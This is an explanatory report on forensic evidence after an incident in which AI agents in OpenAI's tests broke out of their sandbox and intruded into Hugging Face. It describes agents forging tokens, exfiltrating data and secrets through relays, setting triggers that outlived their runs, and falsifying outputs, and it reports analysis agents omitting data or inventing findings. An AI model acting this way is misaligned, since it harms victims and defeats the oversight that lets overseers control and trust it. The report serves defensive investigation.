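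By the same argument, a leak is much easier to prove than to rule out. One reliable record of access to a sixth customer dataset would disprove Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five. To confirm the finding, the company would need evidence that its logs covered every route an agent could have taken to customer data. Where a log no longer exists, Zhao recommends calling the claim undecidable and naming the missing record, instead of treating its absence as evidence either way.

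Records from two network recorders can be compared in the same way, but they rarely match line by line because the recorders may use different timeouts, count headers differently or sit on opposite sides of an address translator. Comparing the total bytes sent between the same two endpoints over an hour is more practical. A large difference shows that at least one recorder is wrong, but not which one. Close agreement is good evidence that both are working, but traffic that took another route would be missing from both.

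### How accurate are the times?

Computer clocks drift. An error of 20 parts per million, which is normal for an inexpensive clock, adds up to 1.7 seconds a day. Most machines correct this with the Network Time Protocol, which compares the machine's clock with a time server's. It uses four readings:

- t1: the machine sends a request, by its own clock
- t2: the server receives it, by the server's clock
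- t3: the server replies, by the server's clock
- t4: the machine receives the reply, by its own clock

The difference between the clocks is then:

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

Suppose the readings are 10.000, 12.030, 12.031 and 10.061 seconds. The offset is (2.030 + 1.970) / 2 = 2.000 seconds, so the machine's clock is two seconds slow. The messages spent 0.060 seconds in transit. The calculation assumes that they took equally long in each direction. If they didn't, the offset could be wrong by up to half the transit time, or 0.030 seconds.

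The recorder should correct its clock and log each offset it measures. If a clock was two seconds slow at noon and eight seconds slow at 18:00, with no correction in between, an investigator can estimate that it was about five seconds slow at 15:00. The investigator should keep the original times and note the correction separately so that others can check it. A clock that an agent controls needs more caution, because root access lets the agent set it to any time. The recorder should get its time from several servers that the agent cannot reach.

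A reader can check a recorder's clock against the store's. Each IPFIX message includes the time the recorder sent it, and the store can add the time it arrived. If messages from one recorder suddenly seem to take five minutes to arrive, or to arrive before they were sent, one of the clocks is probably wrong. Two organisations can also compare clocks using an event they both recorded, such as the start of the same download. If their start times differ by 40 seconds, that suggests shifting one log by 40 seconds to match the other, though a single event could mislead if their recorders define the start differently.

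Someone can write a record today with last week's date even if the system's clock is correct. A trusted timestamp limits this. Under RFC 3161, the owner of a record sends its hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The authority never sees the record. One timestamp on the latest hash of a chain or the root of a tree covers all the records up to that point.

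A timestamp proves that the records existed by the time it was issued, but not when the events they describe took place, or even that they did. An entry covered by a 14:01 timestamp could describe an upload at 14:00, or falsely claim one at 09:00. The store's owner can narrow the period in which an entry could have been added by putting each timestamp into the chain before adding more entries. An entry between the 14:00 and 14:01 timestamps must have been added within that minute, because nobody could have predicted the signature the authority issued at 14:00. This would expose someone who added a record on 20 July and dated it 11 July, since a store that was receiving flow records normally would have had the genuine one within minutes.

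### Records that were false from the start

The hashes, keys and timestamps described here protect a record only after it is written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by altering a harness, the software that runs an agent and records what it does. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness also protected each record with a hash chain, which verified correctly in all 28 runs.

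Dai and colleagues detected all 28 false records by comparing the harness's record with a separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model, looking for entries that appeared in only one of the two. In a harder test, with rules fixed before the runs, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly flag any of 84 clean records as containing invented or rewritten entries. It also found unplanned omissions. In 19 of 28 runs, a widely used harness called SWE-agent had failed to record some of the model's replies.

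Careful reading worked much less well than the comparison. Given only the record, the AI model that best distinguished altered from clean copies detected 49% of the alterations, and a panel of people detected 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Where the second recorder is placed matters as much as its independence. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues made the harness report a failed software test to the model as passed. The log of traffic to the model contained the same false result as the harness's record. Only a log of the processes on the machine, which included the test's real exit code, showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs in which the test failed.

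OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they falsified outputs on their own machines. A second copy of the messages going to the model would also have contained the false outputs. A log of the machine's processes would have helped only if the agents could not change it, and they probably could, because they had root.

Dai and colleagues also checked their outside log against the model provider's copies. All 708 calls matched exactly, so the provider's copies could serve as evidence against a dishonest operator. This would not have worked for OpenAI in July, because it was both the provider and the operator.

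Flow records can be wrong even when nobody meant to deceive. A recorder configured with the wrong sampling rate might report only a tenth of the data that left, yet its chain would still verify, its sequence numbers would have no gaps and its timestamps would be valid.

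## How do investigators work out what left, when, how much and by which agent?

Investigators collect the flow records from every route out of an environment and set aside the traffic they can explain. This leaves a short list of transfers, each with a time, a destination and a size. Unsampled records usually give the size to within a few per cent. Investigators nearly always need other logs to identify the file or the agent, and they can rarely prove that nothing left.

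### The procedure

1. List every exit. Include DNS, virtual private networks (VPNs), shared internal services and any route the agents opened themselves, and note which exits had a recorder.
2. Put all clocks on UTC. Convert local times, then correct for each recorder's measured clock error.
3. Remove duplicates. Join the pieces of split connections, and keep only one record of a flow that several recorders captured.
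4. Subtract normal traffic. Set aside flows that resemble what the same workload did before the incident.
5. Group the remaining flows by destination.
6. Join the flows to workloads and credentials, using logs that identify a container, an account or an access token.
7. Estimate the volume. Deduct headers and resent packets from the bytes on the wire to get the amount of content.
8. State a range. Give the lowest and highest amounts that the records allow, and the assumptions behind each.

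The order of the steps matters. For example, investigators have to correct the clocks before they remove duplicates, because two records of one upload look like separate uploads if their clocks disagree.

It is hard to list every exit through which data could have left, and none of the later steps will reveal one that investigators miss. Agents in OpenAI's sandbox could send traffic through the package service and, in some workloads, through the web cache. On 19 July they added public load balancers. Hugging Face's list would have to include its public datasets and its company VPN, an encrypted route into its internal network. OpenAI reports that agents connected the hijacked Modal sandbox to this VPN at 22:59 UTC on 12 July and downloaded source code through it within two hours. A recorder at the edge of Hugging Face's network would have captured this traffic only in encrypted form, which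 would not show which internal server the data came from.

Investigators who filter out normal traffic can filter out the leak too. On hijacked Hugging Face machines, an agent's script fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Those machines process datasets, so they normally exchange traffic with the platform. An analyst who excluded everything sent to an approved destination would also exclude the stolen data. Comparing each machine with its own past behaviour works better. A fetch every five seconds adds up to 17,280 a day, probably at much more regular intervals than in ordinary dataset processing.

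The comparison period also has to predate the agents' activity. OpenAI's agents were using the package service to reach outside hosts from 26 May, so a comparison with June would have made that traffic look normal.

Grouping requests by destination can expose a leak that consists of many small requests. Swarm traces found that agents had used a link-shortening site to create almost a million web links, which held pieces of more than 80,000 encoded scripts and other payloads. One request to create a link would attract no attention, but if each carried 500 bytes, a million would carry 500 MB. Large services often use many addresses, so analysts should group by name where DNS or connection logs supply one. Agents also had outside services make requests for them, and those services, not OpenAI, would have the records of those requests.

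### A worked example

In this fictional example, a company runs agents on a network with one exit. Another organisation reports that five encrypted files have appeared on a public hosting platform and suspects that they contain a private archive of 16 MB. The company has two unsampled recorders, an inner one before its address translator and an outer one after it. The inner recorder uses local time, which is an hour ahead of UTC. The outer one uses UTC, but its clock is 40 seconds slow.

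| Upload | Start at inner recorder | Start at outer recorder | Corrected start (UTC) | Bytes at each recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:02:10 | 14:01:30 | 14:02:10 | 3.41 MB |
| 2 | 15:02:41 | 14:02:01 | 14:02:41 | 3.41 MB |
| 3 | 15:03:15 | 14:02:35 | 14:03:15 | 3.41 MB |
| 4 | 15:03:44 | 14:03:04 | 14:03:44 | 3.41 MB |
| 5 | 15:04:20 | 14:03:40 | 14:04:20 | 2.91 MB |

A simple search for traffic to the platform returns ten large records totaling 33.10 MB, in two groups about an hour apart. Once the analyst corrects the clocks, the records form five pairs, and the two records in each pair have the same start time, destination and size. So the company's machines made five uploads, and the true total is 16.55 MB.

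In the month before the agents started work, the same machines never sent the platform more than 0.4 MB in an hour. Between 14:00 and 15:00 on the day of the uploads, they sent 16.80 MB. The five uploads account for all but 0.25 MB of this, and the remainder looks like normal traffic. The analyst sets it aside but notes it, because it could contain something important.

The inner recorder gives the address of the machine that made the uploads, and the company's scheduling log shows that three agents were using that machine. A sensor on the machine links all five connections to one agent's container. If the agent had root access, it could have falsified the sensor's data, so the analyst would want a second source. The platform's log could provide one if each agent had its own access token.

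The next step is to estimate how much content the uploads carried. If every packet was 1,500 bytes long and held 1,460 bytes of payload, the most they could have carried is:

16.55 MB × 1,460 / 1,500 = 16.11 MB

The real amount was probably a little lower. Many connections use 52 bytes of headers per packet instead of 40, the machine may have resent some packets, and part of the payload was web request headers and encryption data. If 2% of the payload was resent and 0.5% was this other overhead, the content comes to:

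16.55 MB × 1,448 / 1,500 × 0.98 × 0.995 = 15.58 MB

The analyst can therefore report that the agent's container sent between 15.6 and 16.1 MB of content to the platform, in five uploads that began at 14:02:10 UTC.

This is consistent with a 16 MB archive but does not prove that the uploads contained it. The analyst also needs the archive's exact length in bytes, because some software counts a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. A 16 MB archive would then be 16.78 million bytes, too large for these uploads.

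The amount sent can also differ greatly from the amount of information exposed. Software sometimes converts files to plain text for sending, which makes them a third larger, so a 16.1 MB transfer could contain a 12.1 MB file. If the agent instead compressed documents to a fifth of their size before sending them, the same transfer would contain about 80 MB of documents.

### What would identify the archive?

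The exact size is often the easiest evidence to get. Suppose the archive is 15,873,204 bytes long and the hosting platform reports that the five files total 15,873,236 bytes. The difference is 32 bytes, which is exactly what the encryption program adds.

The exact length match is much more convincing than the estimate from the flow records. Suppose the victim has 2,000 files between 15 and 17 MB, evenly spread in size. About 500 of them would fit the flow estimate's half-megabyte range, but a given exact length would have only about a 0.1% chance of matching any unrelated file. Encryption hides the content but often leaves the size almost intact, although an agent could make this comparison unreliable by adding random padding.

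A hash can identify the content. The encrypted files have different hashes from the original archive, so investigators have to find the key, decrypt the files, join them and compare the result's hash with the archive's. They may find the key in a transcript or on the agent's machine. Without it, they can still compare the hashes of the encrypted files on the agent's machine with the hashes of those on the platform. If the hashes match, the two sets of files are almost certainly identical, whatever they contain.

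Some request logs already include a hash. On 26 May, agents working through OpenAI's web cache requested one file in two Hugging Face datasets by its content identifier. They used Git LFS, a system for storing large files that identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash. Investigators can therefore use the log to identify the exact file the agents requested, even if nobody kept a copy of the traffic. The log entry does not prove that the agents received the file, and OpenAI lists these events only as requests.

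The platform's own log adds the account that uploaded the files, the dataset that received them and every later download. The download records help show who has the data now, which the sender's network records cannot. Copies that outsiders make can also help. HiddenLayer's *Hugging Face agent intrusion analysis* (2026) reports that the security company's monitoring found two public repositories that agents had used as drop points during the July intrusion. The monitoring also automatically catalogued their contents and change histories. Such a copy could preserve the dates and names of uploads even if somebody later deleted the originals, but it would not list who had downloaded them.

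### Who could have recorded the two transfers?

The 731 MB file and the 16 MB archive from the July intrusion both contained private material from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. They took different routes, so different organisations could have recorded them.

| Transfer | Hugging Face | Modal | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 731 MB file to the Modal sandbox | Large outbound flow | Large inbound flow | Only the agents' instructions and any results sent back |
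| 731 MB file to OpenAI | Large outbound flow | Probably nothing | Large inbound flow at the edge, then a similar flow from the package service to a sandbox |
| 16 MB archive, re-uploaded in five parts | Inbound or internal flows, depending on which machine uploaded it | Outbound flows, if the upload came from the sandbox | Outbound flows, if the upload came from OpenAI's network |

OpenAI's counts of outbound traffic would have missed nearly all of the 731 MB file. The copy that went to Modal never crossed OpenAI's network, and the copy that reached OpenAI at 17:28 UTC on 12 July was inbound traffic.

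A large download does produce some outbound traffic, because the receiving machine acknowledges the packets it gets. If the machine sent one 52-byte acknowledgement for every two of the file's roughly 505,000 packets, the total would be:

252,500 × 52 bytes = 13.1 MB

An investigator who looked only at outbound byte counts might mistake this for a 13 MB upload. Checking the packet count prevents that mistake, because these packets average 52 bytes and packets in a bulk upload are usually close to 1,500.

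Hugging Face's outbound records were the best source for finding both copies. At 09:50 on 12 July, agents confirmed that a forged access token worked on Hugging Face's storage service, and they launched a scan of its datasets from the Modal sandbox. If they used the same token for the file, the copy to Modal left between 09:50 and 17:28, when the copy to OpenAI left. An investigator could search that period for flows to Modal's addresses of about 757 MB, the size of the file plus packet headers. The search might also return legitimate downloads, since people routinely use cloud machines to fetch large files from Hugging Face.

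The access log could narrow this down but might identify the wrong person. The agent downloaded the file from a user's account with a token it had made using Hugging Face's own signing material, so the entry could look like legitimate use. If Hugging Face also logs every token it issues, investigators could look for a token that was used but is missing from that log.

OpenAI may have ended up with more than one copy. Package services commonly keep a copy of what they fetch, so one download at the network's edge can supply several agents inside. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator would need to search the cache and check the inner recorder for further transfers of about 731 MB.

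OpenAI's account does not identify the machine that encrypted and uploaded the 16 MB archive. If the agent did this in the Modal sandbox, Hugging Face would have records of about 16 MB going to Modal and five flows with nearly the same total coming back, which would be a good clue that somebody had re-uploaded the data. If the agent used a hijacked Hugging Face machine instead, the upload might have stayed inside the company's network, and a recorder at the network's edge would have captured nothing until somebody outside downloaded the parts. Investigators would then need to report both when the data became public and when it first left.

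### Which agent sent it?

Traffic through a relay is hard to trace to one agent, especially at OpenAI, which launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, according to Wijk and colleagues.

The simplest solution is for the relay to log which workload made each request. The shared credential prevented this at OpenAI until the company removed it from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. But on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. A log entry for an anonymous token can't be traced to an agent unless it also includes the sandbox's address or another identifier. Operators can avoid this problem by giving each run its own credential and refusing anonymous requests.

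Without an identifier, investigators can match traffic on both sides of the relay by time and size. Suppose the relay makes ten outbound connections a second, and 1% of them are about as large as the transfer in question. An agent sends the relay some data, and the investigator looks for an outbound connection of similar size in the next two seconds. About 20 connections fall within that period, so the chance of finding at least one match by coincidence is:

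1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

One match is therefore weak evidence. If the agent sent data five times and there was a match every time, the chance of coincidence would be much lower:

0.182^5 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

This assumes the five matches are independent. They would not be if many agents were fetching the same benchmark files, or if the relay resent failed requests in bursts. Investigators can test the assumption by shifting one set of records by a few minutes and counting how many still match. Those matches are coincidences, so if there are more than the formula predicts, the original matches are weaker evidence.

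The number of agents examined matters too. If investigators tested five requests from each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, the expected number of agents with five coincidental matches would be:

1,200 × 0.0002 = 0.24

That gives roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false match. A match that looks conclusive when investigators test an agent they already suspect is much weaker evidence when they find it by searching all the agents.

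More accurate clocks make a coincidental match much less likely. If investigators could look for a match within 0.2 seconds instead of 2 seconds, only about two connections would fall in that window, and the chance of a coincidence would drop to 2%. The narrower window works only if the two recorders' clocks agree to well within 0.2 seconds and the relay passes data on immediately.

Matching flow records fails when a relay changes or stores the data. In one case, agents had a website screenshot service retrieve data from a Hugging Face machine. The service returned the data as an image, which the agents decoded to recover cloud storage credentials. Hugging Face's flow records would show a small reply to the screenshot service, and OpenAI's would show an image arriving. The two transfers might differ greatly in size, and only the service's own log could reliably connect them.

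Relays that store data also prevent investigators from matching flows by time. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents had a public web-scanning service open pages for them and then read the results in its reports. The website's log would contain the scanner's address, and an agent could collect the report much later. These reports were public, so the investigators could read some of what the agents had retrieved, which flow records would not have shown. The retrieved data included prescription statistics from a test version of an Australian government health agency's website. As far as the investigators know, all of that data was already public.

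Investigators can narrow the list of suspects by checking when each agent ran. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents they studied stopped around the start of 12 July, many hours before the 731 MB file reached OpenAI. But investigators should not rule out an agent just because its run had ended. Some agents set up automatic triggers that sent information to the message board after they had stopped running.

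More than one agent may be responsible for a transfer. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. On 12 July, some workloads published encrypted secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and separate workloads downloaded and decrypted them. Flow records can help identify the agent that sent the data and the one that received it. Investigators need the transcripts or the message board to find out whether another agent had asked for the transfer.

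### Why is volume no guide to stolen secrets?

Passwords and access tokens are too small to stand out by volume, as they typically take up only a few kilobytes. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents took three sets of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 16:18 UTC on 12 July. These secrets, together with credentials the agents harvested from other machines, gave them access to production databases, the company's messaging platform and dozens of outside services. In the fictional example, the 0.25 MB that the analyst set aside as normal traffic could have held 100 secrets of 2.5 kB each.

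Investigators therefore have to judge secrets mainly by access. If an agent could read a password, they should usually assume that it took the password, even if no flow record supports this. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported that it had replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. But judging by access produces a list that mixes secrets agents took with secrets they could have taken. Investigators should keep the two groups separate in their report, and can move a secret to the first group if it turns up on the message board or in a log of later use.

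### When can investigators say that nothing left?

Investigators have evidence that no data left only if their records would have shown a leak. Without such records, they can report only that they found no evidence of one. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a lack of bulk extraction in the logs that someone reviewed doesn't mean that nothing left.

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces, the small applications that users host on its platform. It made a stronger claim about its published packages and container images, which it had "verified clean". A company can verify software by comparing it with a trusted copy, but this comparison can't reveal a leak, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Evidence of a leak has to come from records of access or traffic.

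OpenAI also states its findings with varying certainty. It says it has not identified evidence of harm to the outside storage service's data or systems, beyond the agents' use of one customer's account. It is categorical about its own customers, stating that the activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data". That may well be correct, especially if customer data was on separate systems that the agents could not reach. But OpenAI does not describe the records behind the statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rests on proof that the systems were separate or on a search that found no evidence of impact.

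Evidence that no data left requires all of the following:

- Every exit had a working recorder, including any exit that the agents created.
- The records are unsampled and cover the whole period from the agents' first possible access until somebody cut them off.
- The agents could not reach the recorders or the store, and checks for altered or missing records found no problems.
- The recorders passed a practical test, in which staff sent a file of known size through each exit and found it in the records.
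- Investigators can explain all the traffic, or can show that the unexplained part is too small to contain the data in question.

Because of the last condition, it is much easier to rule out the theft of a large file than a small one. Suppose that 40 MB of outbound traffic remains unexplained after an incident, and that the data could have been compressed to a tenth of its size at most. The largest amount that could have left is:

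40 MB × 10 = 400 MB

If the other conditions hold, investigators can say that a 731 MB file did not leave in full. They cannot rule out the theft of half of it, or of a customer list. To say that no passwords left, they would have to account for practically every byte, which is realistic only on a network that should have no outside traffic.

Logs can indicate that no data left. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) treat ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, differently depending on whether the intruders also took data. DataGuidance, a legal information service, quotes one of the guidelines' examples, in which an attack on a hospital affected the data of thousands of employees and patients, but the logs "show no outward data flow in the timeframe of the attack".

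Logs like these are good evidence if they covered every exit and the intruders could not change them. To protect logs from changes, the Board recommends copying them all to a central server, possibly with signatures or cryptographic timestamps, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples*. The "timeframe of the attack" should start when the intruders first got in, not when they began to encrypt files. For OpenAI's agents, a search that started with the alert on 19 July would have missed both CyberGym transfers, which happened a week earlier.

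A negative finding is weakest when investigators have only part of the evidence. Majid and colleagues, at Asymmetric Security, had only public data and 48 hours. They found requests for configuration files that a climate data website might have exposed by mistake, and an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return extra records. They found no evidence that either succeeded, but the organisations that ran those websites would have much better records of what their servers sent back. A server log that shows a short error message in reply to a request for a private file is direct evidence that the request failed. It does not rule out successful requests that reached the server by another route, so the organisation still has to search for those.

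## How do defenders use the records while an incident is still open?

Defenders use the records to decide which credentials to revoke, which machines to isolate, whom to warn and when the incident is over. They usually have to decide before the records are complete. OpenAI had evidence of its agents' behaviour from late May, so better records alone would probably not have prevented the July intrusion. But comparing records connected the two companies' investigations on 20 July, and a shared flow record might have done so three days earlier.

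### Which decisions depend on the evidence?

Responders should revoke any credential that may have been stolen, without waiting for proof. A needless revocation interrupts some work, but a stolen credential that still works can let an agent back in. Dubach notes that agents read one stored object at Hugging Face that contained 136 keys. The sensible response is to replace all 136, even if the logs show that agents used only a few.

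Defenders can leave most stolen credentials active if they revoke only those found in an incomplete search of the logs. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of Hugging Face's fuller account, reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted their data, and analysts recovered the rest after reproducing the encryption key.

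Responders should deal with signing keys first. A service uses a signing key to mark access tokens as genuine, so an agent that holds the key can make new tokens after responders cancel the old ones. Agents obtained signing keys at both companies.

Responders can start deciding which machines to isolate by checking flow records of internal traffic, which show which machines exchanged data with a compromised one. Tailscale, which makes Hugging Face's VPN software, says the agent used a stolen key to enrol 181 machines, while noze says it reached 181 devices that were already enrolled. If Tailscale is right, responders could simply remove the new machines. If noze is right, they would have to examine 181 of the company's own devices, and the VPN's flow logs could show which ones the agent had contacted. Those logs help during an incident only if the customer has turned them on and somebody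 is watching them.

Defenders can also use evidence to avoid isolating machines unnecessarily. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the package service's cache with their own version, and any test machine that fetched it could have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had fetched it. The service's download log would only weakly support that finding, because agents became administrators of the service on 13 July and might have been able to alter the log. A flow recorder inside the network could provide a second check, since fetching an image usually moves a lot of data.

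Warning another organisation requires the least evidence. A mistaken warning may waste a few hours of the recipient's time, and the recipient can reply with information the sender lacks.

Defenders need the most evidence to declare an incident contained, and a fall in activity is not enough. Attack traffic dropped early on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, but the remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code the next day. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, one mistook the errors for a temporary fault and decided to wait, according to Wijk and colleagues.

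Attackers can also have a way back in when the network is quiet, because a file sitting in a cache produces no traffic. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access at OpenAI using key material left over from earlier attacks. By 23 July, after containment had begun, OpenAI staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version of the model with little traffic.

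Responders need to test that the old credentials fail, confirm that they have replaced the signing keys, and account for the traffic at every exit. They also need a list of running agents from a source other than the network, because a running agent may send no traffic for days.

### How did the two investigations meet?

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous agent system that worked from many short-lived sandboxes over a weekend. In hindsight, that description fits OpenAI's tests well, but Hugging Face gave no network addresses, server names or account names that another company could search for. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

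After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders analysed a file that agents had stored on an outside platform. This led them to the one account the agents were using to store stolen data and attack tools. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account and called the company to have the credentials revoked.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI realised the incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials. OpenAI's written report is more cautious, treating the two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced as evidence of a possible connection, and the matching hostname and outside account as further support.

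The caution is justified because agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public sources, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. If the two credentials came from that collection, the match would suggest a connection but not prove it. The hostname is stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI server. The shared account makes coincidence very unlikely.

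The match also depended on OpenAI copying the files before taking them down. If responders had deleted the files without copying them, to protect the exposed credentials, they would have had no Hugging Face credentials to call about that day.

### What could a shared flow record have shown earlier?

The second download of the 731 MB file is the best candidate for an earlier match between the two companies' records. It reached OpenAI through its package service at 17:28 UTC on 12 July. Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI one line with the receiving address, the time and the size, about 757 MB including headers. OpenAI could then have looked for the transfer in its own records and traced it from the package service to a sandbox running ExploitGym, which had no legitimate reason to fetch a private file.

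If the companies had done this when they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI would have learned of the connection two days before its agents took over a cluster, and might have stopped the tests in time.

Hugging Face would first have had to notice the download, and the forged token could have made it look legitimate. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so large transfers to its addresses may have been routine. If the traffic left through a rented cloud network, the address might have identified only the cloud company.

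Hugging Face's logs probably held another trace of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July, Hugging Face's platform rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But automated requests from AI companies are common, and a flow record of a rejected request would look like any other short exchange.

For most of the attack, the companies' flow records would have had little in common. The agents worked mainly through the hijacked sandbox at Modal, so Hugging Face's records would contain an address at Modal, which many other companies use. Modal was better placed to see both sides. Hugging Face contacted it on 13 July to lock the agents out, and records of who had connected to the sandbox might have pointed to OpenAI a week before the match, or only to another relay, because the agents used several.

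Flow records could have given the companies a reason to compare credentials and account names sooner, but the records do not hold those details, so they could not have supplied the evidence that connected the investigations on 20 July. Responders can exchange a short list of addresses, times and sizes without waiting for a formal preservation request, because it reveals little about customers' files.

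### Which warnings did OpenAI have?

OpenAI had several chances to respond before its agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

| Date | What OpenAI observed or recorded | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | It reports no decision |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a machine probes many others for a way in. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
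| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' activity. Responders found an unauthorised persistent user, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands | It took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and deployed a rebuilt version |
| 6 July | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed | It reports no decision, and cyber tests resumed the next day |

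The decision on 27 June is the clearest case of OpenAI having evidence and not acting on it. Responders had correctly identified the source of the sweep and how the agents were communicating. On the evening of 26 June, agents had also created two administrator accounts on the package service. Checking the service's administrators could have revealed these accounts, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked.

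Staff who knew about the message board also failed to make its importance clear to the people in charge. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the communication meant. They treated the outage as a break-in through a software flaw, fixed the flaw and allowed testing to restart. The rebuilt service went online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

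The three failed requests on 6 July were a small sign that agents were still looking for a way out. OpenAI includes them in its chronology but does not say when staff first noticed them. If investigators first found them in the log weeks later, the entries were of no use to responders at the time.

Some evidence was missing or hard to use, including which agents made requests under the shared credential. The agents' transcripts contained much more information, but OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

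That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had again let the test continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects teams that receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had established that the sweep was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as serious enough.

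Hugging Face had a similar problem. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that the company did not raise their priority or combine them in time. Its monitoring eventually connected them. Agents first ran a command on a production machine at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, and the last action analysts recovered came about 46 hours later, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

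### Should responders preserve evidence or clean up first?

Cleaning a machine destroys evidence on it, but leaving it connected lets the agent continue. Analysts recovered records of 7,677 agent actions from 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face incident, or about 5.3 a minute. At that rate, if defenders spent 20 minutes copying a connected machine's memory, the agent would take about 107 more actions. It may also use that time to delete evidence.

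OpenAI opened an incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, preserved the package service's storage, and had a rebuilt service online less than five and a half hours later. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage, but it could still have kept a copy of the old storage. OpenAI's chronology gives times to the minute for messages from May and June, so some record of them evidently survived.

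After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI replaced the software on the compromised machines with a clean version and began rebuilding the whole cluster. It does not say whether it first copied the machines' disks and memory. If it did not, it may have lost encryption keys and programs that existed only in memory. Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised machines, and its disclosure does not mention making copies either.

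A sensible order of capture starts with evidence that will disappear soonest, unless collecting it would let the agent do more damage:

1. Suspend automatic deletion in every log store, including transcripts, and ask affected organisations to do the same.
2. Block the compromised machines' network connections and revoke their credentials, but leave the machines switched on. Keep the network recorders running.
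3. Copy what a shutdown would erase, such as memory, running programs and open connections. On a virtual machine, a snapshot can capture the memory and disk together.
4. Copy anything that agents or outsiders can still change, such as message boards, public datasets and accounts on other platforms. Then disable these instead of deleting them.
5. Copy the disks and the logs stored on them.
6. Hash the copies, send the hashes to someone outside the affected systems, and only then reimage the machines.

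With enough staff, responders can do the third and fourth steps at the same time. If data is leaving a machine and they cannot block its connections, they should switch it off, even though this erases its memory.

Disabling something before deleting it takes little effort and helps preserve the records. On 20 July, OpenAI both disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and made the copy of the board that Wijk and colleagues later studied. Hugging Face's main source, the log on the Modal sandbox, was even easier to lose. If somebody had deleted the sandbox before Hugging Face retrieved the log, most of the 17,613 recovered actions might have been lost.

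Responders also need to discuss their plans somewhere the agents can't read them. By 11 July, agents had a working token for Hugging Face's messaging platform, so they might have been able to read a plan posted there. A separate messaging system with new accounts would avoid this problem.

### Can AI analyse the records?

AI can analyse the records much faster than people can, but its reliability varied greatly between the two investigations. Hugging Face ran AI agents over the attack log to rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

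Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and explains that the safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

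Safeguards also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters. Before an incident, an organisation should therefore choose a model for this work and test it on realistic attack logs. A model the victim can run itself is safer, because an outside provider might refuse the work or turn out to be involved in the incident.

The $400,000 of model use in the METR investigation comes to roughly $300 per transcript. This spending sped up the analysis but did not make it reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that one analysis agent had left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings.

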